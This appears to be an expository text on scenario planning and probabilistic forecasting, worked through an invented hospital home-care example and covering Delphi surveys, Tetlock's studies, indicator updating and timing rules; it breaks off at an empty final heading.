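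The main conclusion of one survey is that scenario planning takes less time than people expect, and that experience shortens it further, but the evidence for this is weak. The 128 respondents reported what share of their working time they had wanted to give to the exercise and what share they gave. Of these, 62 gave less than they had wanted, 61 gave the same and five gave more. The typical respondent had wanted to give 41–60% and gave 20–40%. Those who gave less may have done so because the work was quicker than they expected, or because other duties got in the way.

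The finding about experience is also doubtful. In the survey's correlations, people who had taken part in more exercises gave a larger share of their time, as did people whose organisations did more scenario planning. Only the number of years since the course was clearly correlated with giving less time.

Computers mostly shift the work to an earlier stage. Polyscene searches for scenarios in seconds, but a person first has to describe every type of event. Abdelwahed and colleagues based their 65 conflict actions on an existing catalogue of political events. No such catalogue existed for shipping, so they assembled 17 types of event from five sources and worked out the conditions and effects themselves. The hospital's planners would probably have to do the same for home care, but they could then rerun the search whenever an insurer changed its rates.

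## Putting probabilities on scenarios

The hospital's board still needs to know how likely *Full House* is, because it is the only scenario in which a full-size wing would be worth building. Many scenario planners would decline to give a probability because they think it would mislead the board, while forecasters think the board would be worse off without one.

### Why many scenario planners refuse

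The planners' best argument against probabilities is that nobody can list every possible future. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as the roll of a die, people know all the possible outcomes but not which will occur. In a large world, events keep happening that nobody had listed as possible. Derbyshire and colleagues consider probabilities legitimate only in small worlds, and scenario planning a tool for large ones.

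Health care in 2036 looks like a large world, one where planners can't list every possible outcome. A new drug might keep most heart patients out of hospital, or an insurer might buy the network, and neither event appears in the hospital's four scenarios. If the planners give the four scenarios probabilities that add up to 100%, they leave no probability for futures they failed to imagine.

Planners also worry that assigning probabilities narrows people's attention. A board told that one of four scenarios has a 60% probability may prepare only for that one, although the point of writing four was to prepare for surprises.

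Long-range probabilities may not contain much information. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, argues that intelligence analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present, but that even the most experienced do no better than chance when they forecast a break from the norm or change over a long period.

One way to avoid the problem is to choose plans that don't depend on a forecast. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) summarises a book by three RAND analysts, Lempert, Popper and Bankes. They reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable and combine scenarios with quantitative decision methods. The hospital's board could likewise look for a plan that does tolerably well in all four scenarios, such as a wing built in two stages.

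### What forecasters reply

Forecasters point out that the board's choice implies a probability even if nobody writes it down. Suppose, with invented figures, that a full-size wing would leave the network $60 million better off than a staged one in *Full House* and $40 million worse off otherwise. If money is all that matters, the two options break even when *Full House* has a 40% chance, so a board that builds the full-size wing is acting as if the chance were at least that high. The board has to state its probability before anyone can ask a member why it isn't 20% or score it later.

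Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid this, and can make things worse. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

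Showing the board each scenario's probability next to what it would cost is a simple answer to the worry about narrowed attention, because a 10% chance of a ruinous loss is a good reason to prepare for it.

The incomplete list of scenarios is a harder problem, but the board can avoid much of it by asking about outcomes instead of stories. The number of patient days on the wards in 2036 will be well above today's level, close to it or well below it. These three outcomes cover every possibility, even if the cause is a drug that nobody has heard of yet. So the planners are right to refuse to give a probability to a story that is meant to cover a quarter of all possible futures, but they can still give one to "ward days fall by more than 10%".

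Even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers three to five years out, according to *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run some of the largest studies of forecasting. The hospital's decision looks ten years ahead, but the board only needs to know whether the probability of *Full House* is above or below 40%. If the planners can honestly say it is between 10% and 30%, that is enough to decide against the full-size wing. If they can only say it is between 20% and 60%, the board should value flexibility, and the staged wing looks better.

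### Why detailed stories seem more likely than they are

Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of a war between the United States and China. People may think a war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war from any cause. It can't be, because the second category includes the first. Psychologists call this the conjunction error. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the following year, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability.

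The extra detail supplies a cause, which makes the event easier to imagine. But it also rules out every other way the event could happen, so it can only lower the probability. Scenarios are especially prone to the error because their writers deliberately add causes and details to make a story vivid enough to hold a board's attention.

The hospital's convergence hypothesis shows how quickly the probability falls. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that home care will reach a fifth of the region's inpatient days by the end of 2036 if, and only if, three conditions hold by then:

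- insurers pay for care at home;
- doctors use monitoring devices widely;
- ward nurses are still in short supply.

Suppose the planners give each of the three conditions a 70% chance. (This figure, like all the hospital's figures, is invented.) If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The whole story sounds more likely than that because each condition sounds likely on its own.

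The planners don't think the conditions are independent. They might put payment at 70%, the devices at 80% if insurers pay, and the nurse shortage at 90% if both of the others hold. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50%. This is higher than the 34% they would get under independence because they think the three developments tend to occur together. A team that expects a convergence therefore has to be able to defend its conditional probabilities. The separate probabilities don't determine the chance of all three, since three events with a 70% chance each could all occur together with any probability from 10% to 70%.

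The 90% for the nurse shortage is questionable because it makes a shortage more likely where the devices are common, although the planners had scored the devices as easing the shortage. One defence is that a conditional probability doesn't have to describe a cause. The planners also scored the shortage as promoting both payment and devices, so a region that has both has probably had a shortage. If the planners decide that the easing effect is stronger and lower the 90% to 60%, the probability of the hypothesis drops back to 34% and the convergence disappears.

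### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Consultants often sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, which is a real problem among experts. Scoblic and Tetlock report that events the political experts in Tetlock's long-running study considered 100% certain occurred 80% of the time. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested whether imagining other futures would reduce this overconfidence.

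In experiments that the economist Bryan Caplan describes on Econlib, Tetlock had experts imagine many scenarios about whether Canada would break up and about the future of the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and for Canada the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for things that did not happen.

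Tetlock borrows the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs are sure that they understand the forces that drive politics, while foxes are more curious and more willing to accept complexity. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercise did most harm to foxes who specialised in the country in question. A specialist on Canada, for example, can work out in detail how the Maritime provinces would cling to Ontario after Quebec seceded while Alberta courted the United States. A fox takes each of these stories seriously, which makes it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind. Hedgehogs, whose overconfidence the exercise was supposed to cure, dismissed the odd stories and barely changed their probabilities.

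The finding on accuracy rests on only two topics, and in both the experts raised their probabilities for changes that never came. If Canada had broken up, the same exercise might have made their forecasts look better. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, so this doubt does not apply to them.

Rescaling such numbers so that they add up to 100% can distort an expert's judgement. Suppose an expert starts at 80% for a united Canada and 20% for a break-up, and after the exercise gives 78% to a united Canada and a total of 80% to various kinds of break-up. Dividing by 1.58 gives 49% and 51%, which makes a break-up more likely than not, though the expert began by thinking it unlikely and has learned nothing new about Canada. It is safer to have everyone write down probabilities before the workshop and explain any large change afterwards.

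### Outcomes that add up

Probabilities should add up to 100% only if the outcomes are exclusive, meaning no two can both happen, and exhaustive, meaning one of them must. The hospital's four scenarios meet this test if each axis has a date and a cut-off. "Insurers pay", for example, could mean that insurers covering at least half of the region's patients pay the full hospital rate at the end of 2036. Every possible future then falls into exactly one scenario.

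The planners can fill in the boxes from estimates they have already made and one more, a 60% chance of a nurse shortage if insurers pay but doctors rarely use the devices. The probability that insurers pay and nurses are scarce is then 50% with the devices and 8% without them, or 59% in total when added before rounding. They can then find the other boxes by subtraction, because payment and the shortage each have a 70% chance overall.

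| | Nurses are scarce | Nurses are plentiful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insurers pay** | 59% (*Waiting List*) | 11% (*House Call*) | 70% |
| **Insurers don't pay** | 11% (*Locked Ward*) | 19% (*Full House*) | 30% |
| **Total** | 70% | 30% | 100% |

*Full House* comes out at 19%, well short of the 40% that would justify a full-size wing.

The table also shows a problem with *Waiting List*, the story in which home programmes can't hire nurses and the wards stay crowded. The planners' own hypothesis is that home care takes off whenever insurers pay, nurses are scarce and doctors use the devices, and this covers 50 of the box's 59 points. The story fits only the other 8 or so. A board that saw "59%" next to *Waiting List* would conclude that crowded wards were the most likely future, when the planners believe almost the opposite. The 59% is the probability of the whole box, and the story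 describes only one of the things that could happen in it. The planners should either split the box or rewrite the story.

Conditional and overall probabilities also have to be consistent. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities with and without some other event, weighted by how likely that other event is. The planners put the nurse shortage at 70% overall and at 90% if insurers pay and doctors use the devices, a combination with a 56% chance. The shortage must then have a 45% chance if either condition fails, since 0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.45 is 0.70. If the planners estimate that last chance directly at 65%, their conditional figures imply an overall probability of 79%, and they have to change at least one of the numbers.

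So nobody should expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. If the planners feel sure that next year's news will make them more confident in home care, they should be more confident already. Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, meet this standard. Dai and colleagues looked at 2,088 cases in which relevant news arrived and found that, at every price level, the average price after the news was within one percentage point of the average before it.

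### Updating on indicators

Once the planners have a probability, they can use Bayes' rule to update it when an indicator appears. Suppose they start with the hypothesis at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Their indicator is that two of the region's five largest insurers pay the full hospital rate by the end of 2028, which they think is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If this happens, the odds double to 2 to 1, and the probability rises to 67%.

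The planners also have to update if the indicator doesn't appear, and by how much depends on how likely the indicator was to begin with. The table compares two indicators that are both twice as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

| Chance of the indicator | Hypothesis if it appears | Hypothesis if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% if the hypothesis is true, 30% if false | 67% | 36% | 7% |
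| 10% if the hypothesis is true, 5% if false | 67% | 49% | Less than 1% |

The last column shows the indicator's value of information. It uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The rare indicator would be dramatic if it appeared, but it most likely won't, and the planners will then learn almost nothing. A good indicator must be informative and have a reasonable chance of either appearing or not appearing.

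People tend to update too little. According to Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock calculated that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by 19%. If those figures carried over to the hospital, a fox would move from 50% to about 60% instead of 67%, and a hedgehog to about 53%. The planners can guard against this by writing down how much more likely each indicator is under the hypothesis than otherwise, before they know whether it will appear. If it does, they can calculate the new probability from that estimate, which makes it harder for a manager who wants the wing to dismiss the evidence.

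### Clusters of short-term questions

Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Scenarios cover the distant future but are too broad to score, while forecasters can answer only narrow questions about the next year or two. They propose giving each scenario a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate whether the world is heading towards it. Each question must pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague.

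Scoblic and Tetlock's example uses four scenarios for China in 2050 from a RAND report. For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If the forecasts for a whole cluster of questions start to move the same way, the government has a reason to rethink its strategy. Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock see an advantage in also forecasting the signs, because knowing that the chance of China taking the island has risen from 10% to 20% is useful to the US Navy before anything has happened. Asking varied questions also makes analysts less likely to read too much into one sign.

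In this example, both answers were "no" because China did not take the island and its economy grew by only about 5% in 2023. Few people in 2020 expected a "yes" to either question, so these answers are weak evidence about China in 2050. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend choosing informative questions, but they don't say how far each answer should shift the probability of a scenario. Someone still has to judge that, and that judgement can be wrong like any other. Scoblic and Tetlock also report no test of the whole method.

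There is also a gap between the questions people can score and the things they care about. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a Washington research centre that has tried to put question clusters into practice, treats this as a problem of measurement. No single number captures "tensions between the United States and China", so analysts have to find observable figures that come close. The hospital has an easier task because patient days can be counted.

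RAND has since worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a fuller procedure, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman. A team writes scenarios, breaks them down into drivers and signals, turns the signals into forecast questions, and keeps the questions with the highest value of information. As the forecasts change, the team feeds them back into the scenarios and revisits its assumptions when an answer surprises it. The paper's summary offers no evidence on whether the procedure improves accuracy.

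### Conditional trees

Researchers have tested one part of the chain, the choice of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, developed a method called conditional trees. An expert starts with a distant outcome, gives it a probability, and then names nearer events that would greatly change that probability. These events form a tree in which each event makes the next more or less likely.

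In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. The interviewees named events at three dates before 2100, and the institute's staff turned these into 75 questions precise enough to score. For example, the staff defined "administrative disempowerment" by a list of thresholds, one of which was AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds about the final outcome.

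McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions about events by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions about 2050 to 2070, they were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

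The ninefold gap is large, but the platform questions were easy to beat because people had picked them for being interesting, not for being relevant to extinction. The eight superforecasters also spent a minute or less on each question. The measure depends on how much they expect to change their minds, and whether they do can't be checked until the first questions resolve in 2030. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

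The experts and the superforecasters also tended to find different questions informative. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harm caused by AI, while the experts gave more weight to how capable the systems were and whether their developers could make them behave as intended. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because so few people took part. The hospital's planners should still expect similar differences. A finance director and a ward manager may need different evidence before they change their minds about home care, so the monitoring list should include both kinds.

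McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is laborious and recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. They also suggest that language models could do some of the work.

### Can language models find good indicators?

Dai and colleagues tested this with events that had already happened. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave eight language models the same news articles from before a 30-day window. Each model had to propose one question that would be settled during that window and whose answer would change people's minds about the market's question. Another model identified when the answer became known, and they compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after. They measured the change in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a 50–50 question.

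Questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, moved the market by 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random from the window. Only three of the eight models did clearly better than random. The largest price movement in each window averaged 0.129 bits, but nobody could reach that ceiling, because Dai and colleagues could find those movements only in hindsight and prices also move for unrelated reasons. More capable models did better, and the newest models tested were from early 2026, so today's models may do better still.

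The questions were still useful. Dai and colleagues told other models the answer to each of Claude Opus 4.6's questions and asked them to forecast the market's question again. The models' Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, which shows that knowing the right intermediate fact helps. The improvement overstates the practical benefit, because a real forecaster doesn't know next month's answers in advance.

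The exact wording of a question can matter a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, traders in one market were betting on whether any of the jewels would be recovered by the end of the year. One model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest *and charge* one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when the police arrested two people on 25 October, but by only 0.002 bits when prosecutors filed charges four days later, because traders had already taken the news into account. The hospital's planners could make the same mistake by waiting for an insurer's first payment when the useful news was the announcement of the new rate.

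### What rounding costs

People who accept that scenarios need probabilities may still object to a figure as precise as 19%. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. If there is no other difference, the planners could say "unlikely" without losing any information.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much worse Brier scores became when they rounded each forecast to one of a few categories. With three categories (low, medium and high), for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for a tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. The 380 questions covered matters such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

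| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 6% worse | 15% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3% worse | 18% worse | 49% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |
| All | 0.153 | 2% worse | 12% worse | 31% worse |

So the forecasters' exact numbers reflected more than conviction, and rounding them reduced accuracy more for better forecasters. The figures for superforecasters exaggerate the effect because they are averages of percentage changes, and superforecasters often had scores near zero. Someone who says 2% about an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The losses on the median question were less extreme, at 10%, 55%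 and 142%.

Rounding reduced accuracy most at the ends of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts to seven categories, those near 50% became only 2% worse, while those below 14% or above 86% became 86% worse. Rounding to the seven-phrase scale that US intelligence agencies recommend, which has narrow end categories for chances below 5% and above 95%, made superforecasters' forecasts only 6% worse. Ordinary forecasters' most extreme numbers were less valuable, and rounding them slightly improved the score on the median question, as one would expect if these forecasters were slightly overconfident.

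Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers would take each phrase to mean the middle of its range, which Kennedy did not do. Expressing probabilities in words therefore probably loses more accuracy in practice than this rounding did.

The tournament's forecasts were about events 76 days away on average, so the study can't show how precise the hospital's planners should be about 2036. Most of the volunteers chose multiples of five or ten, which seems sensible for the planners' questions about what insurers will do next year. The planners can't defend anything more precise than "about 20%" for *Full House*, because the scenario is ten years away and its probability is built on five other estimates.

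## Judging when to act

The hospital network's planners think there is a 50% chance that home care will deliver a fifth of the region's inpatient days by the end of 2036. The network would need about three years to set up its own home-care programme, because it has to train nurses, buy devices and agree contracts with insurers. Starting too soon would leave staff and equipment idle, while starting too late would let a competitor take the patients first. The board can't work out when to start from the 2036 probability alone.

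### How protocols describe timing

The simplest way is to sort developments into broad classes, such as 2–3 years away, 4–6 years away, and 7 years or more. This is quick and doesn't require planners to claim more precision than they have, but a single class can't describe a range of possible dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planners put the chance that home care reaches a fifth of inpatient days at 10% by the end of 2029, 20% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2036. They would probably choose "7 years or more", since the 50% date is ten years away. The board might then set the subject aside for five years, despite the 20% chance that home care will reach that level by then. The last class also has no upper limit, so it includes both developments that are eight years off and developments that will never happen.

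The Delphi method can forecast when something will happen. Organisers send experts the same questionnaire at least twice, show them a summary of everyone's answers after each round, and let them change their own. The median answer, the year that splits the replies in half, becomes the forecast. Japan has run these surveys about every five years since 1971, asking experts about the next 30 years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) lists 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents for the fifth survey, published in 1992. That is a typical size for a national survey; *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) gives an average of about 2,000 participants and up to about 450 questions each. In the version in the Government Office for Science toolkit, 12 to 16 experts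 rank issues by importance and give no dates.

A median date can hide the experts who think the event will never happen. Suppose nine experts answer the hospital's question. Five name 2030, 2031, 2033, 2035 and 2038, and four say "never". The median of the five dates is 2033, but only three of the nine experts expect home care to arrive by then. If the team counts "never" as later than any date, the median is 2038.

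Repeating the question also makes experts agree more, but that doesn't mean they become more accurate. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that answers about timing converged more than other answers. For about a fifth of the topics, the repeat round moved the expected date at least two years later. Their analysis does not show whether the later dates were more accurate.

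A "three horizons" chart shows timing as three curves. The first falls as today's arrangements fade, the third rises as new ones spread, and the second rises and falls between them as people adapt. In the Government Office for Science version, participants place each emerging change on the third curve at the point where they think it will become mainstream. The chart has no place for a change that might never become mainstream. Participants can either leave a doubtful idea off the chart or give it a date, and readers can't tell a confident date from a guess.

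Hype curves describe the attention a technology receives. In the best known, from the research firm Gartner, expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner places each technology on the curve and marks how long it should take to reach the plateau, from under two years to more than ten, or marks that it expects the technology to become obsolete first. Because the obsolescence mark is only a yes or no, a technology with a 40% chance of failing can carry the same mark as one with a 5% chance.

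### How accurate the dates have been

Japan's surveys have the longest record. Yokoo reports that panels of experts reviewed the first five and judged that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say in which year something had come true. The 70% figure is often taken as a good result for Delphi, but it does not show that the dates were right.

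Most of the 70% is also partial. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly two decades after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
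| 5th (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% doesn't prove that the experts got worse, because the later surveys had harder questions. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to come true within about ten years, but under 2% of those in the fifth. More of the later questions were also about whether something would be in widespread use, which a panel can seldom mark as completely achieved.

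A later check of 1,596 topics from the 1990s surveys again found that about 70% had come true at least in part. The "partly realised" category included topics with unclear definitions that had come true to some extent (Institute for Future Engineering, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology*, 2023), so vague wording raised the score.

Individual topics show large errors in both directions. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. They answered just before the announcement in February 1997 that Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, already existed. Yokoo attributes the error to the use of the median, which hides the views of a well-informed minority. Experts were too optimistic about a treatment that stops cancer from spreading, and each survey has set a later date for it. The fifth survey put practical use in 2007,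 and the ninth put general clinical use in 2032. Other topics became obsolete, such as the fifth survey's forecast that an international ISDN network, an early digital telephone system, would cover almost every country by 2004. An alternative technology made the network unnecessary.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts made by different methods. Expert forecasts had the largest number of events that came true, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about timing. Forecasts were better over shorter horizons. Events were as likely to happen later than predicted as earlier, so a team can't correct its dates by adding a few years to all of them.

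These comparisons are weaker than they look. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for reliable evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and many were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988. There was also usually no simple rival method to compare them with, and Muehlhauser did not find the baseline that Fye and colleagues used convincing.

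A precise forecast can be useful even when its date is wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 about five years later. The forecast was wrong under strict scoring, but it would still have helped someone building sea defences.

Informal checks suggest that most technologies don't follow the full hype curve. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's yearly charts and found that more than 50 of some 200 technologies had appeared only once, though Gartner often renames technologies, so some of these may have returned under another name. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that about a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never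 recover. A board that sees home care in the trough therefore shouldn't assume that it will recover.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range judgement comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could not fully score until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers these forecasts, which were about things that change slowly. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The experts had studied the subject professionally, and the other forecasters were mostly specialists in something else.

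The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better, alongside the score for always saying that nothing will change.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
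| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for the other. Even at 25 years, though, both groups were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" and a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons within 25 years, while non-experts gave 52%. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply giving high probabilities to every country.

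The nuclear result rests on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so one different decision in Islamabad or Pyongyang could have changed it considerably. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose the topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they list these weaknesses themselves. The study still refutes the claim that nobody can say anything useful about events more than a few years away. But the hospital can't learn from it whether specialists in home care are more like the nuclear experts or the border experts.

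The planners can check their own numbers against one of the findings. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, gives a 63% chance over a century. Most forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. The hospital's planners raised theirs by more than a steady yearly rate would. At a steady rate, their 10% by the end of 2029 would become 16% by the end of 2031 and 30% by the end of 2036, but they gave 20% and 50%. They are assuming that the yearly chance rises from about 3.5% to about 9%. This makes sense if payment and devices reinforce each other, but the planners should tell the board that they are assuming it.

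### Deriving the action window

The board needs to weigh the cost of being late against the cost of being early. Let L be the cost of each year the programme is ready too late, E the cost of each year it is ready too early, and F the probability that home care has arrived by the planned date.

Now suppose the board considers delaying readiness by a month. If home care has already arrived, the delay costs an extra month of lateness, or L ÷ 12. If it hasn't, the delay saves a month of idleness, or E ÷ 12. The twelfths cancel, so a delay is worthwhile as long as

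(1 − F) × E > F × L

which is the same as F < E ÷ (E + L). F rises as time passes, so the network should be ready at the date when the probability of arrival reaches E ÷ (E + L). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to decide how many papers to stock when unsold copies waste money and missing copies lose sales.

If being late costs four times as much as being early, the programme should be ready by the time the chance that home care has arrived reaches 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The planners expect that chance to reach 20% by the end of 2031. Preparation takes three years, so the network has to start by the end of 2028. The board would have missed that date if it had waited for home care to become more likely than not.

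The table shows the expected cost of several dates if each idle year costs $1 million and each late year costs $4 million. It assumes that the probability rises evenly between the planners' dates, starting from zero at the end of 2026.

| Ready by the end of | Chance that home care has arrived | Expected cost of lateness | Expected cost of earliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | $0.6m | $5.0m | $5.6m |
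| 2031 | 20% | $1.8m | $3.3m | $5.1m |
| 2033 | 32% | $3.9m | $1.8m | $5.7m |
| 2036 | 50% | $8.8m | $0 | $8.8m |

Being ready at any time between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032 raises the total by at most $0.2 million above its lowest point, so the action window for starting runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. A window is more appropriate than a single date because nobody knows these probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

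### Non-arrival and other errors

In half of the planners' futures, home care does not reach a fifth of inpatient days by the end of 2036. The planners treat these futures as if home care reached that share on the last day of 2036, when they would close or reuse an idle programme. In the table, these futures account for $2.5 million of the $3.3 million expected cost of being early if the programme is ready in 2031.

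If the planners looked only at the futures in which home care arrives by 2036, they would start two years too soon. A 10% chance of arrival by 2029 would become 10 out of 50, or 20%. Under the rule, the network would then have to be ready by the end of 2029 and start by the end of 2026. A Delphi median that drops the experts who answered "never" also gives too early a date.

A later horizon, such as 2040, would raise the expected cost of an idle programme but would not change the date, because the rule depends only on the probability that home care has already arrived.

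If the 20% date is wrong by two years, the start date moves by two years as well. The network has to start by the end of 2026 if the 20% date is 2029, which leaves no time for further study, but it can wait until the end of 2030 if the date is 2033. Planners who keep to 2031 in either case lose an expected $0.5 to $0.6 million. This is small compared with the total, but only because each year of delay costs the same as the last. If a competitor could sign an exclusive contract with the largest insurer, the network might lose the whole market by starting one year late.

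The ratio between the cost of being late and the cost of being early matters at least as much as the forecast, though teams tend to spend far more time on the forecast. If being late costs nine times as much as being early, the threshold is 10% and the programme should be ready by the end of 2029. If it costs twice as much, the threshold is 33% and the date moves to early 2034. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50% and the date is the end of 2036.

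The rule also covers only when to be ready, not whether to set up the programme at all. Without the programme, the expected cost by the end of 2036 would be $8.8 million, compared with $5.1 million if it were ready in 2031. Counting only the years to 2036, setting it up is therefore worthwhile only if the one-off cost is below about $3.7 million.

### Triggers fixed in advance

If the board sets a trigger instead of a date, it can wait for a fact rather than act on a forecast. The planners write down an indicator, the level at which to act, the action and the person responsible for it. For example, a trigger might read, "When two of the region's five largest insurers pay the full hospital rate for care at home, the chief operating officer starts setting up the programme." The planners have to write the trigger down before the evidence arrives, as they do with their estimates for updating.

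A trigger is useful only if it comes early enough. If insurers start paying four years before home care reaches a fifth of inpatient days, the network has a year to spare. If they start two years before, the programme opens a year late and loses $4 million. The planners can estimate the gap from regions where home care spread earlier. If the gap is too short, they can pick an earlier sign, such as an insurer's request for bids, but it will produce more false alarms. They can also shorten the preparation, for instance by training a small group of nurses now.

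The absence of a trigger is also evidence. In the previous section's calculation, the planners' probability fell from 50% to 36% if two insurers were not paying by the end of 2028. If the chances for earlier years fall in proportion, the 20% date moves to the spring of 2033, and the network can wait until the spring of 2030 to start. The end of 2028 should therefore be the deadline for deciding whether to start, not for starting automatically.

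### Adaptation pathways

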